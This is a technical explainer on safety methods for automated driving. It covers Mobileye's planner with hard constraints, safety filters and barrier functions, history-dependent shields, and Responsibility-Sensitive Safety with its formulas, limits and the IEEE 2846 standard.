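Suppose the other car arrives after 0.4 seconds (*j* = 4). The cost is 0 if the ego vehicle arrives after 0.9 seconds, 0.2 if it arrives after 0.7 seconds, and 0.7 if it arrives first, after 0.2 seconds. The "take way" cost swaps *i* and *j*, so it would be 0.3 for arriving after 0.2 seconds and 1 for arriving after 0.9 seconds.

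A high target speed can outweigh these costs, but the planner must always satisfy its hard constraints. The paper gives two examples: no point of the trajectory may lie off the roadway, and none may be close to another car's predicted position at about the same time. If the network wrongly picks "take way" for a car that will reach the crossing point at the same moment, the planner discards every trajectory that would lead to a collision and chooses the lowest-cost one from the rest.

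The policy gradient still works with this planner. The learner's action is the choice of desires, and the planner counts as part of the environment, so it drops out of the gradient just as the other drivers do. An earlier approach to safe reinforcement learning constrained the policy's parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues couldn't use it because it requires linear constraints, and a deep network's parameters affect the car's path in a highly nonlinear way.

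### The options graph

The set of possible desires is too large to choose from at once. With ten other cars, seven lateral positions and three labels per car give 7 × 3¹⁰ = 413,343 combinations, not counting the choice of speed. The 250 steps of an episode also add noise to the gradient.

The options graph breaks each decision into a series of small ones. At every node, a small network picks one of a few branches. The first node separates preparing for the merge from driving in the merging area, and the next decides whether to change lane. If the car wants to move from lane 2 to lane 3, another node chooses between "go" (lateral position 3), "push" (2.5, on the lane marking) and "stay" (2). The next choice is whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed. Finally, the graph labels the other cars one by one, using the same network parameters for each. With ten other cars, that makes about 14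 small choices. Engineers can see which branches the car took, which is much harder with a single large network.

The graph shortens the effective episode in two ways. Once the higher nodes have chosen to change lane and go, training can judge the labels over the next two or three seconds, which is 20 to 30 steps. The higher decisions have to be judged over the whole 25 seconds, but the car can make them once a second instead of ten times, which leaves about 25 decisions. Both changes cut the number of steps about tenfold, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate.

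However, short episodes miss delayed consequences. Suppose the ego vehicle goes ahead of a driver who blocks its merge five seconds later. If training evaluates labels on three seconds of driving, it can't connect the blocked merge with the label that caused it. Someone also has to define a sensible reward for each short episode.

### What the demonstration showed

Imitation was the first stage of training, but a recording shows only the path a human driver took, not which branches of the graph would have led to it. The researchers could infer the "give way" and "take way" labels from who ended up in front. They trained most of the other nodes indirectly, by maximizing the probability of the human's trajectory under the whole graph.

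The double merge is hard for conventional planners because enumerating everything the cars might do takes too much computation. The demonstration suggests the design can handle it in simulation, but the published videos include no measured results or comparison with another method. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called it "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment", because the sensing, simulator, planner and some of the data were proprietary.

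### What the hard constraints guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the split lets them always ensure functional safety. That claim is too strong for the constraints they describe, because the plan covers one second and the car needs longer than that to stop.

An ego vehicle travelling at 16 metres per second, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, needs two seconds and 16 metres to stop. If a broken-down car stands 16.1 metres ahead and no extra clearance is required, a plan to hold speed for one second satisfies the constraint, because it takes the ego vehicle only 16 metres. After a tenth of a second at that speed, the gap is 14.5 metres, and even with full braking the ego vehicle hits the other car at about 5 metres per second.

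A sensible choice of desires would have slowed the car much earlier, but then the car's safety would depend on the learned part. The paper presents its constraints as examples, so Mobileye's planner may have had others that prevent the problem.

Planning further ahead would fix the example but make the constraints depend more on prediction. If the planner expects a driver to hold their speed and the driver accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the predicted position is off by 1.5 metres after one second, 6 metres after two and 13.5 metres after three. The design therefore takes rare crashes out of the reward, but its constraints still depend on other drivers' hidden intentions.

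### Keeping a fallback available

Many later systems let the learned policy propose a complete trajectory and pass it through a safety filter. The filter can avoid the one-second problem by testing whether a simple fallback controller could still stop the car after the next step. For a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, the test is

*d* − *v*Δ ≥ *v*² / (2*b*)

where *v* is the car's speed, Δ the length of a step and *b* the fallback's braking. The left side is the distance that remains if the car holds its speed for one more step, and the right side is its stopping distance. With the figures from the example, the car needs at least 17.6 metres, so the filter brakes before the gap has shrunk to 16.1.

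The guarantee then carries over from each step to the next. Either the proposal passes, so the fallback will still be available afterwards, or the fallback takes over while it can still stop the car. This holds only if the brakes deliver *b* and the obstacle doesn't move towards the car. Stopping must also be safe, which it may not be in a motorway lane.

### Working backwards from unsafe states

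Reachability methods apply this reasoning to policies and situations with no simple stopping formula. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) calculates two sets of states. The *feasible* set contains the states from which the existing policy stays safe forever. The *recoverable* set contains other states from which some sequence of actions leads safely back to the feasible set.

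To find the feasible set, they give every state that is safe at present the value F = 1 and every unsafe state F = 0. They then repeatedly update the safe states:

F(*s*) ← F(the state that follows *s* under the policy)

The first update removes states that lead to a crash in one step, the second removes those that lead to a crash in two steps, and so on until an update removes no more states.

Suppose a policy never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, although the car can manage 8. At 16 metres per second, the policy needs 32 metres to stop before hitting an obstacle, while full braking needs only 16. Distances above 32 metres are therefore feasible, those between 16 and 32 are recoverable, and anything shorter ends in a crash. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the filter takes over and brakes fully. After one second the car is doing 8 metres per second with 8 metres left, which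 is just enough for the policy to stop, so the filter hands back control.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. They also retrained the whole policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. A scenario counts as unsafe if the car collides or leaves the drivable area.

| | Original policy | With the filter | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios | 244 | 140 | 726 |
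| Originally unsafe, now safe | – | 117 | 111 |
| Originally safe, now unsafe | – | 13 | 593 |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this figure counts only the repairs. Including the 13 new failures lowers it to 43%, which is still a large improvement. The filter also did far less damage than retraining, but the policy was retrained only on scenarios that the original had failed, so it was likely to get worse at the others.

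The filter intervened in about 85 (5.8%) of the originally safe scenarios and about 202 (82.8%) of the 244 originally unsafe ones. If scenarios play out as before when the filter does nothing, the filter missed about 42 of the unsafe scenarios and intervened without success in another 85.

These failures are consistent with the theory, which assumes that the sets are exact and that each state and action lead to one known next state. In practice, neural networks estimate both sets, so the filter is a learned component too. The second assumption also fails around other drivers, because F has the same value whether or not a nearby driver is about to yield.

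In one of the repaired scenarios, the ego vehicle was slowing for a red light when another car entered its path from the side. With the original policy, the ego vehicle braked and crashed. The filter intervened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total, and made the ego vehicle accelerate past with 53 centimetres to spare. The other car followed its recorded path, so it couldn't react.

### Control barrier functions

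Calculating whole sets of states is difficult when there are many cars. A control barrier function replaces the set with a formula *h* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter accepts an action only if

*h*(next state) ≥ ρ × *h*(present state)

for some fixed ρ between 0 and 1. Each step can then use up only a fraction of the remaining margin, so *h* never reaches zero.

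Let *h* be the gap to a stationary obstacle in metres, with ρ = 0.9 and ten steps a second. At a gap of 10 metres, the car may approach by 1 metre in the next step and by 0.9 metres in the one after. To slow from 10 to 9 metres per second in a tenth of a second, it must brake at 10 metres per second squared. A car that can brake at only 8 metres per second squared will break the condition. A barrier function therefore has to account for braking ability, or the filter has to check further ahead.

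*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks further ahead. It predicts several steps of the car's motion and applies the condition to each. The prediction must also end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the car safe. If a proposal fails, the filter searches for a different target point, such as one that leads around an obstacle.

An inaccurate model weakens the guarantee by a provably bounded amount. If the real *h* can fall short of what the condition requires by up to ε at each step, *h* may eventually fall to −ε/(1 − ρ). An error of 5 centimetres per step can therefore use up half a metre of clearance with ρ = 0.9, or 5 metres with ρ = 0.99. Another driver who approaches 1 metre per second faster than predicted adds 10 centimetres of error per 0.1-second step, so engineers need a limit on other drivers' behaviour before they can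 say how much clearance is enough.

Li and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on a small driverless vehicle. On a corner with two obstacles, a conventional controller with the barrier condition built in succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. In one run it got past the first obstacle and hit the second. Their proof rules out such a collision if its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed. The learned policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the filter switched off. Twenty attempts are too few to rank the two, but the collision shows that a controller can be unsafe even when it isn't learned.

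### Shields for rules that depend on history

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier and can't be expressed as a distance. An example is "Once a school bus has put out its stop arm, don't pass until the arm is back in." If a lorry now hides the arm, the current view doesn't show whether the car may pass.

Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". A program then converts the rule into an automaton, a small machine with a fixed list of modes. For the school bus, the modes are "free", "must wait" and "violated". The automaton switches to "must wait" when the arm comes out, and stays there while the lorry blocks the view. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) adds the automaton's mode to the ordinary state. This larger state contains all the history the rule needs, so whether the car is about to break the rule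 depends only on that state.

A shield uses this larger state to check each action. In RECREG, it allows action *a* at step *t* only if

P(the car ever breaks the rule | *a* now, backup policy afterwards) < ε_t

and otherwise lets the backup policy act. The limits ε_t must add up to no more than the risk that developers accept for the whole episode.

For a merge of 250 steps and a total risk of 10⁻⁹, the limit is 4 × 10⁻¹² per step. Such a probability is too small to measure with any realistic amount of driving, so it has to come from a model of the surroundings. Older shields used a pessimistic model that engineers wrote by hand, which is practical only for simple rules or well-understood environments. RECREG can also learn the model, or the risk itself, from experience. Its theory mainly covers problems with finitely many states, and real traffic isn't one of them.

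### How industry combines learned and conventional planning

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and driving software to carmakers, outlines such a design in a product brief for its Halos safety system (NVIDIA, 2025). The brief shows a conventional chain of perception, prediction and planning next to an end-to-end model. Checks for anomalies and uncertainty, together with safety guardrails, determine whether the car follows the "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

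Mercedes-Benz uses this software in its new CLA. According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack in the car does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Matt Cragun, speaking at an industry event in September 2026, described an arbitration layer that evaluates the trajectories from both stacks in real time and selects one. In the same report, a speaker from the consultancy PwC calls combining rule-based constraints with end-to-end judgement the mainstream approach.

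According to TechInformed (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the car goes back to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when it is not very confident. This criterion can fail because a network can be confident and wrong, particularly in situations that were rare in training. A geometric check of the trajectory doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the network's confidence. The product brief includes both kinds of check, but gives no threshold for either and no figure for how often the fallback plan takes over.

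The guardrails NVIDIA described in June 2026 are deterministic, rule-based functions. They include automatic emergency braking, a fallback controller that millions of ordinary cars already have. It usually acts only when a collision is close, so it can prevent many crashes or make them less severe, but it doesn't keep the car in states from which the car can always stop.

The fallback's behaviour also depends on whether anyone can take over. According to NVIDIA's safety report, the system hands control to the driver if, for example, heavy rain affects the sensors, and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. A driverless car has nobody to hand over to, so it must keep working after a fault until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition".

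Such designs have spread faster than evidence about them has accumulated. Guan and colleagues still list safety assurance while driving as an open problem for end-to-end systems.

### When the filter can't see the danger

A filter checks the proposed movement against the car's picture of its surroundings. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, a trajectory through that pedestrian passes every test. Even a perfect filter would have let the Waymo car in Austin pass the school bus if it had relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer.

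Running two stacks helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If each stack misses one hazard in 1,000, independently of the other, both miss the same hazard one time in a million. But if they share cameras, and one hazard in 10,000 is invisible to those cameras, both miss at least one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the safety checks on its driving model as independent. How much these checks add depends on whether their sensors and perception software are independent too.

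### A policy that leans on its filter

Training behind a filter can make the policy worse. Suppose the policy proposes to enter a gap at either 14 or 18 metres per second, and the filter rejects both and keeps the car in its lane. Both proposals then receive the same return, so the gradient does not push the policy towards the less dangerous one.

Li and colleagues measured this in simulation. They started with a policy trained by imitation, then trained several versions of it by reinforcement learning with the filter switched on. To test each policy alone, they switched the filter off and kept only an ordinary controller to follow the policy's target points. They counted a trip as safe if the car reached its destination without colliding, leaving the road or committing any other safety violation.

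| Training | Safe trips, filter off | Corrections, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.0% | 3.3% |
| Then reward alone | 42.0% | 37.1% |
| Full method, without learning from corrections | 86.4% | 5.0% |
| Full method, without predicting future corrections | 91.6% | 2.0% |
| Full method | 100.0% | 0.7% |

Training on reward alone made the policy much less safe. The filter didn't fully compensate, since this policy accumulated about a hundred times as much safety cost during filtered training as the full method did. A developer who saw only the filtered driving could easily miss how much the policy itself had deteriorated.

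The full method trains the policy to imitate the filter's corrections. A second network predicts how much correction each action will lead to later, and the policy learns to avoid actions with high predicted correction. This rewards slowing down early enough that the filter never has to act. The results come from five training runs per method on simulated roads with obstacles, so they are stronger evidence of the problem than of how well the method would work in traffic.

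The 2016 design has this dependence built in. The network that chooses the desires never has to learn to avoid crashes, because the planner prevents them. That makes learning easier, but it leaves little protection if a constraint is missing or a prediction is wrong.

### When the filter does the driving

A filter that often intervenes changes how the car drives. In the nuPlan scenarios that were originally unsafe, Guan and Li's filter was active 39% of the time. Neither the policy's training nor the filter's design specifies the combined behaviour. Each intervention can take the car into situations that were rare in the policy's training. Interventions can also be harmful, as in the scenarios that were safe without the filter but became unsafe with it.

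The number of interventions depends heavily on what the filter assumes about other drivers. If it assumes the car in front could stop instantly at any moment, the earlier test requires a gap of 17.6 metres at 16 metres per second with full braking, and 33.6 metres with a more comfortable 4 metres per second squared. In city traffic with gaps of 20 metres, a filter using the gentler braking would brake constantly. Other drivers would move into the space this opened, and it would have to brake again.

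If the filter instead relies on a prediction that the car in front will keep moving, it intervenes much less often but fails when that driver brakes hard. Engineers therefore need a rule for the worst behaviour they can reasonably expect from other drivers. Mobileye proposed such a rule, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which a filter can apply to every trajectory that a learned policy generates.

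## What does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantee?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for how much room a car must keep around it and what it must do when it no longer has that room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed it in 2017 and last revised their paper in October 2018. A car that follows the formulas is supposed never to cause an accident, but it can still be in one that someone else causes.

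### Why no car can rule out every crash

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the driver on the left suddenly steers into it, the ego vehicle can't prevent a crash. Such positions arise on any motorway with more than two lanes, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid them only by staying parked.

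A planner that still tries to guard against everything others might do ends up not moving, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *L2B* (2020) describes how, above a certain level of crowding, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or takes needless detours. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives one cause, which is that cautious predictions of where each person might go combine to block every path. More accurate predictions don't solve this on their own, because even a robot with exact predictions of everyone's path can freeze if it has no model of how people cooperate with it. In a merge, there may be no long enough gap if every driver in the next lane holds their speed, but one might open if the ego vehicle began to move over.

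RSS's solution comes from the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. People must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter reading, in which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. They rejected it because such a car would block traffic.

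### Five rules, and limits instead of forecasts

RSS starts from five rules that any driving instructor might give:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in dangerously.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others haven't yielded.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The formulas turn these rules into conditions on positions and speeds that the car can check immediately. When a condition fails, the situation is "dangerous" and the car must carry out a "proper response", usually braking.

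RSS assumes that the driver in front might brake at any moment, with a fixed limit on how hard, so the ego vehicle doesn't have to work out whether they intend to. This covers any driver who stays within the limit, whatever their intentions, temperament or memory, so RSS does not need the Markov assumption.

### The following distance

For a car behind another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

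*d* = max(0, *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*))

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car, *v*_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* during the response time, then brakes at no less than *b*. *B* is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

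Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values from a study that calibrated RSS on recorded human driving: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), then

*d* = 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 ≈ 70 metres

If the rear car can also brake at 8, its braking distance falls to 58.5 metres and the safe distance to about 11. Changing one value at a time gives:

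| Change to the example | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 70 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 103 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 81 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 126 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 31 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 11 m |

The mathematics doesn't determine which row is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may expect of each other. A high *B* makes the assumption true more often but also makes the car more defensive.

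A small error in *B* can undo the guarantee. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 11.4 m, calculated for a front car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 9 m/s². If the rear car speeds up during its response time, as the formula allows, it hits the front car at a relative speed of nearly 6 m/s.

### Why the rules work

The proof uses induction over successive stretches of driving. A stationary car may not set off while its distance to the car in front is unsafe, so the first stretch begins at a safe distance. The cars can't collide while the distance stays safe, because they would first have to pass through unsafe distances.

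If the distance now becomes unsafe, the ego vehicle may accelerate at no more than *a* for the response time and must then brake at *b* or harder. The safe distance is by definition enough for this response, even if the front car brakes at *B* until it stops. The cars therefore don't touch before the distance is safe again or the ego vehicle has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait for a safe distance before setting off. Either way, the next stretch begins at a safe distance and the same argument applies.

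When there are many cars around, the ego vehicle applies the formula to each one separately. Each calculation gives an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the vehicle stays within the lowest limit. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for somebody approaching from behind. If it did, that requirement could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the ego vehicle would have to consider all the cars together.

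Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes, junctions and obstructed views, and prove that no collisions occur if *all* road users respond properly. They then define a road user as responsible for an accident if that user did not respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible, partly by definition.

### Crashes without blame

Under RSS, a car can kill somebody without being to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian on the pavement at a crossing who has a red light while the ego vehicle has a green one. The vehicle may drive at normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it still has room to stop, but if it is too close to stop, it hits the pedestrian and is not responsible under RSS.

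There can even be a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The ego vehicle may have been unable to see the stationary vehicle and had no room to swerve. RSS allowed it to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The car in front broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. To be able to stop in time from 30 metres per second, the ego vehicle would need a gap of about 45 metres even if it braked at 10 metres per second squared, and the paper notes that motorway drivers often keep much less.

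The fifth rule partly addresses this problem. If another driver fails to respond properly, the ego vehicle assumes they will continue their present movement. It must look for an evasive manoeuvre that avoids the collision, restores a safe distance and breaks none of its duties to other road users. If no such manoeuvre exists, the rule does not prevent the crash.

Another objection is that a vehicle can be at fault under the rules for behaving helpfully. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes cases in which other road users benefit when a vehicle departs from the proper response. One example would be a driver who moves too close to a neighbouring car to let an ambulance through. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their definition of responsibility to agree with how people interpret the law, but in such a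 case it probably wouldn't.

RSS therefore does not provide a crash rate. The rate depends on how often other road users exceed the assumed limits and how often the ego vehicle can still avoid a crash when they do. Developers can study much of this in recordings of ordinary traffic instead of waiting for crashes involving their own cars. This partly avoids the mileage problem, but the most dangerous violations are rare in recordings too.

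### Lane changes, junctions and hidden road users

Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The safe sideways distance allows for both cars drifting towards each other during the response time and then straightening out, plus a small margin for ordinary wobble. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, but they are safe as long as they stay far enough apart sideways. If one starts to move towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe and the proper response is to stop moving over.

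The proper response depends on which distance, longitudinal or lateral, was still safe just before the danger began. A car that is too close to the one in front in the same lane must brake, while one cutting in must stop moving sideways. The ego vehicle therefore has to remember how the situation arose, although RSS doesn't require it to forecast what others will do.

These rules are demanding in the double merge. If all cars travel at 16 metres per second and the driver behind the gap has a response time of one second, with the other values as before, the ego vehicle needs 41.5 metres between itself and that driver before it moves across. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) of Intel admits that the manoeuvres people use to make space when cutting in are often provably unsafe, although most don't end in a crash. A car that obeys RSS can still edge towards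 the lane marking while the sideways distance is safe, and complete the merge once somebody has dropped back. The learned policy therefore has to get a driver to open the gap, and RSS determines when the gap is long enough.

At junctions, where routes cross, the distance between two cars is safe if any of the following is true:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route.
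- One car is ahead and the other can stop behind it.
- The two cars can't reach the same place at the same time.

A green light gives the ego vehicle priority, but the vehicle must still brake, if there is enough room, to avoid hitting someone who has run a red light and is stuck in the junction.

The RSS formulas require priority as an input, and they can't determine it when a police officer is directing traffic or cones have closed a lane. Both situations have led to Waymo recalls. If the ego vehicle doesn't know which route another car will take, RSS also requires a response that is proper for every possible route. This is safe, but it can make the ego vehicle hesitate at a junction where a human driver would make a good guess. Hasuo suggests that future rules should take account of indicators, because what a driver can expect from others depends on whether they have signalled.

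RSS also needs assumptions about hidden road users. If the ego vehicle had to allow for a car approaching at any speed from behind a building, it could never pull out. RSS therefore lets it assume a maximum speed for hidden cars, depending on the road and who has priority. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't suddenly step into its path. These assumptions make the rules practical, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a van.

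### Friction, hills and brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the information the formula requires about the road and the cars. Intel supported the work and employed Weast. The formula's two braking values depend on the tyres, the road surface, the slope and how sharply the road bends. A car's brakes may be worn, hot or wet. The car in front may have better brakes or tyres than expected, and in snow it may be braking on a cleared strip while the ego vehicle is on ice slightly to one side.

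On a 10% descent, gravity reduces each car's deceleration by about 1 metre per second squared. With the same braking force as before, the safe distance at 30 metres per second rises from 70 to about 101 metres, because the rear car is assumed to brake less hard and so loses a larger share of its deceleration.

Ice is much worse. For two cars at 25 metres per second, with the ego vehicle on ice and the car in front on a good surface, Koopman and colleagues calculated a safe distance of more than half a kilometre. In their most extreme example, even a very long gap is not enough, because the car in front slides down an icy hill and up the other side, then slides back and hits the ego vehicle at the bottom. No single set of values works in all these conditions. Values suitable for a dry road would be dangerous on ice, but the caution needed on ice would make the car unusable on a dry road.

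They also found a gap in the formula. It calculates where the two cars will stop and assumes that they are closest once both have stopped. This is true if the front car can brake harder than the rear one, as the original proof assumes. If the rear car can brake harder, the cars can collide while both are still moving, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

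Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lorry in front is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the other values as before, the original formula requires a gap of 17.6 metres. But the ego vehicle gains 20.7 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so if it starts 18 metres behind, it hits the lorry. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases and use the larger of the two distances.

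For the varying conditions, they propose dividing driving situations into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill. Engineers prove safety separately in each region, using that region's worst-case values. The uncertainty is then whether the car has identified the right region. For example, a car could switch to the ice values before crossing a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it can't see any ice. The proofs remain sound within each region, but engineers still have to measure the probability that the car chooses the wrong one.

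### Letting the values change with conditions

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt to choose the values automatically. Every two seconds, a vision-language model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting from a camera image. A fixed mapping converts the labels into a friction value and an estimate of how well the car can see ahead. These set the RSS-based limits within which an ordinary controller drives the car, updating its commands 20 times a second. The limits also account for tyres sharing their grip between braking and steering, so a car turning on snow has less braking available.

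In the CARLA simulator, the system completed every trial and did better than both a conventional controller and an earlier controller guided by a vision-language model. Its surface labels cover only the conditions tested, which were dry, wet and snow, so it has no label for ice. The guarantee also depends on the label being correct. Yang and colleagues note that snow can cut friction by half or more. If both braking values in the earlier example halve, the safe distance grows from 70 to 131 metres, so a car that mistakes snow for dry road keeps little more than half the distance it needs.

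*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. Engineers prove safety for a range of possible parameter values, and the car starts with a wide range and narrows it as it gathers evidence. Narrowing the range can only permit more actions, so the car is most restricted at the start. The narrowing still relies on statistics, and the proof no longer applies if the true value lies outside the range.

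*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, infers the acceleration and braking limits of other vehicles from their recent movements. This is reasonable for prediction but risky as the basis of a safety limit, because a driver's gentle braking over the past few seconds doesn't show how hard they would brake for a child.

### How closely people follow, and what that means for traffic

If RSS requires much larger gaps than people keep, cars that obey it will slow traffic or encourage others to cut in. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured gaps in Waymo's recordings from six American cities. It scored drivers against the three-second rule, which recommends staying at least as far behind the next car as you travel in three seconds. Drivers who kept the full distance scored 1, and those who kept half scored 0.5.

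The mean score was 0.867. Over half the drivers averaged 1, and almost 80% averaged at least 0.75. Drivers with nobody within three seconds ahead of them also scored 1, so these figures make the drivers who were following someone look more careful than they were.

Whether the same drivers would satisfy RSS depends on the values chosen for its parameters. At 15 metres per second, the three-second distance is 45 metres. The example values for RSS, which include a response time of 0.3 seconds, require 21 metres, or a score of 0.47. Bogdoll and colleagues found hardly any averages below 0.4. But 0.3 seconds is far too short for a human driver. With a response time of one second, RSS requires 38 metres, or a score of 0.85, and at least a fifth of the drivers averaged less than that. Large driving studies could help regulators choose realistic values for different roads and vehicles. Beale and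 Ali (2025), in *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development*, present a method for summarising following distances in this way and apply it to 34 million miles driven by more than 3,400 people.

RSS could reduce or greatly increase the capacity of a road, depending mostly on whether the rear car may assume it can brake as hard as the one in front. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second, about 1,440 pass per lane per hour with gaps of 70 metres, and about 6,600 with gaps of 11 metres. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000.

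Althoff and Lösch tested the objection in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using recordings of thousands of American vehicles. They assumed that each car was automated and drove exactly as its human driver had, but with a much shorter response time, and found that the cars could then drive safely at the recorded distances. This is a good reply to the objection when both cars can brake about equally hard, because almost all of the required distance then comes from the response time. It is a weaker reply if the ego vehicle has to allow for a car in front with much better brakes.

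Cut-ins remain a problem. In the Waymo recordings discussed earlier, people cut in ahead of the automated car with a median gap of 7.58 metres. With the example values, that gap is too short if both cars are travelling at the same speed above about 8 metres per second. The automated car would have to brake after most such cut-ins at city speeds, even though the other driver broke the rule.

*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) generalises RSS to any agreed way of braking, including one that starts gently and builds up. It also proposes the approach for human-driven cars, as a system that brakes mildly when the driver gets too close. Ordinary emergency braking starts only when a collision is a second or two away, so it would allow a car to drive 3 centimetres behind another at almost the same speed. The gentler system starts earlier, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate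 that it could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. That figure is a projection based on what existing sensors can detect, not a measured result.

### When the car misperceives its surroundings

The proof uses true positions and speeds. If the front car is travelling at 29 metres per second and the ego vehicle measures that speed as 30, the calculated safe distance is 3.7 metres too short. If the ego vehicle doesn't detect the car at all, it doesn't calculate a safe distance from it.

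Weast replies that RSS at least shows which errors matter. Missing an object matters if it prevents a proper response, so missing one 50 metres from the road, which the car would have ignored anyway, makes no difference. Engineers can add distance to allow for small measurement errors. For larger ones, Weast recommends two independent sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. If each has a relevant failure once in 10,000 hours, both would fail together once in 100 million hours.

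This makes testing much easier, since 10,000 hours without a failure is a realistic target for a small fleet. But as with the two driving stacks discussed earlier, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and heavy rain can affect cameras, radar and lidar at the same time. The formula does not account for this, so the proof covers only the driving policy's decisions, and the perception system must be validated separately.

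### Reconstructing the proof

Hasuo separates the legal, common-sense and mathematical parts of RSS, and describes an RSS rule as a condition the car can check now, paired with a response that keeps it safe from then on. Carrying out the response whenever the condition holds must avoid a collision, and the response must also be responsible towards others. Each car's safety proof depends on the assumption that the others behave responsibly, and its own responsible behaviour lets them make the same assumption.

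Hasuo proved the first requirement for one car following another. The argument for the second is only informal, because the five rules are not precise enough for a theorem. Each proof also covers only one type of situation, and a complete guarantee would need some rule to apply at every moment of every journey, across an enormous number of situations. Hasuo thinks the work is still worthwhile, because the proof of a rule remains valid and even an incomplete set of rules can protect the car in the situations it covers.

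Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can act as a safety filter around a learned policy. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a fallback controller carries out the proper response when the RSS condition is about to fail, and returns control to the learned policy only once the condition holds with some margin. The proof then has to cover only the switch and the fallback controller, not the learned policy.

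Hasuo also pointed out that the existing handwritten proofs could contain mistakes that a computer would catch. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since formalised the rules for following another car and proved them safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. This removes most doubts about the algebra, but a theorem prover can't check whether a real driver will brake harder than 8 metres per second squared.

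### IEEE 2846

An industry standard now covers the choice of assumptions. IEEE, an engineering association, approved IEEE 2846 in March 2022 and published it that April. IEEE (2022) still lists it as active. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard specifies which kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour a safety model must consider. It applies to any such model, so developers don't have to use RSS.

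A companion document, IEEE 3321, followed in April 2025. It guides developers in deciding which assumptions apply in a given scene and in finding and validating values for them. An amendment to the original standard, IEEE 2846a, adds more scenarios and types of road user. According to IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the formal version was due that summer. The working group's eight active voting members then included Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, but not Mobileye or Intel.

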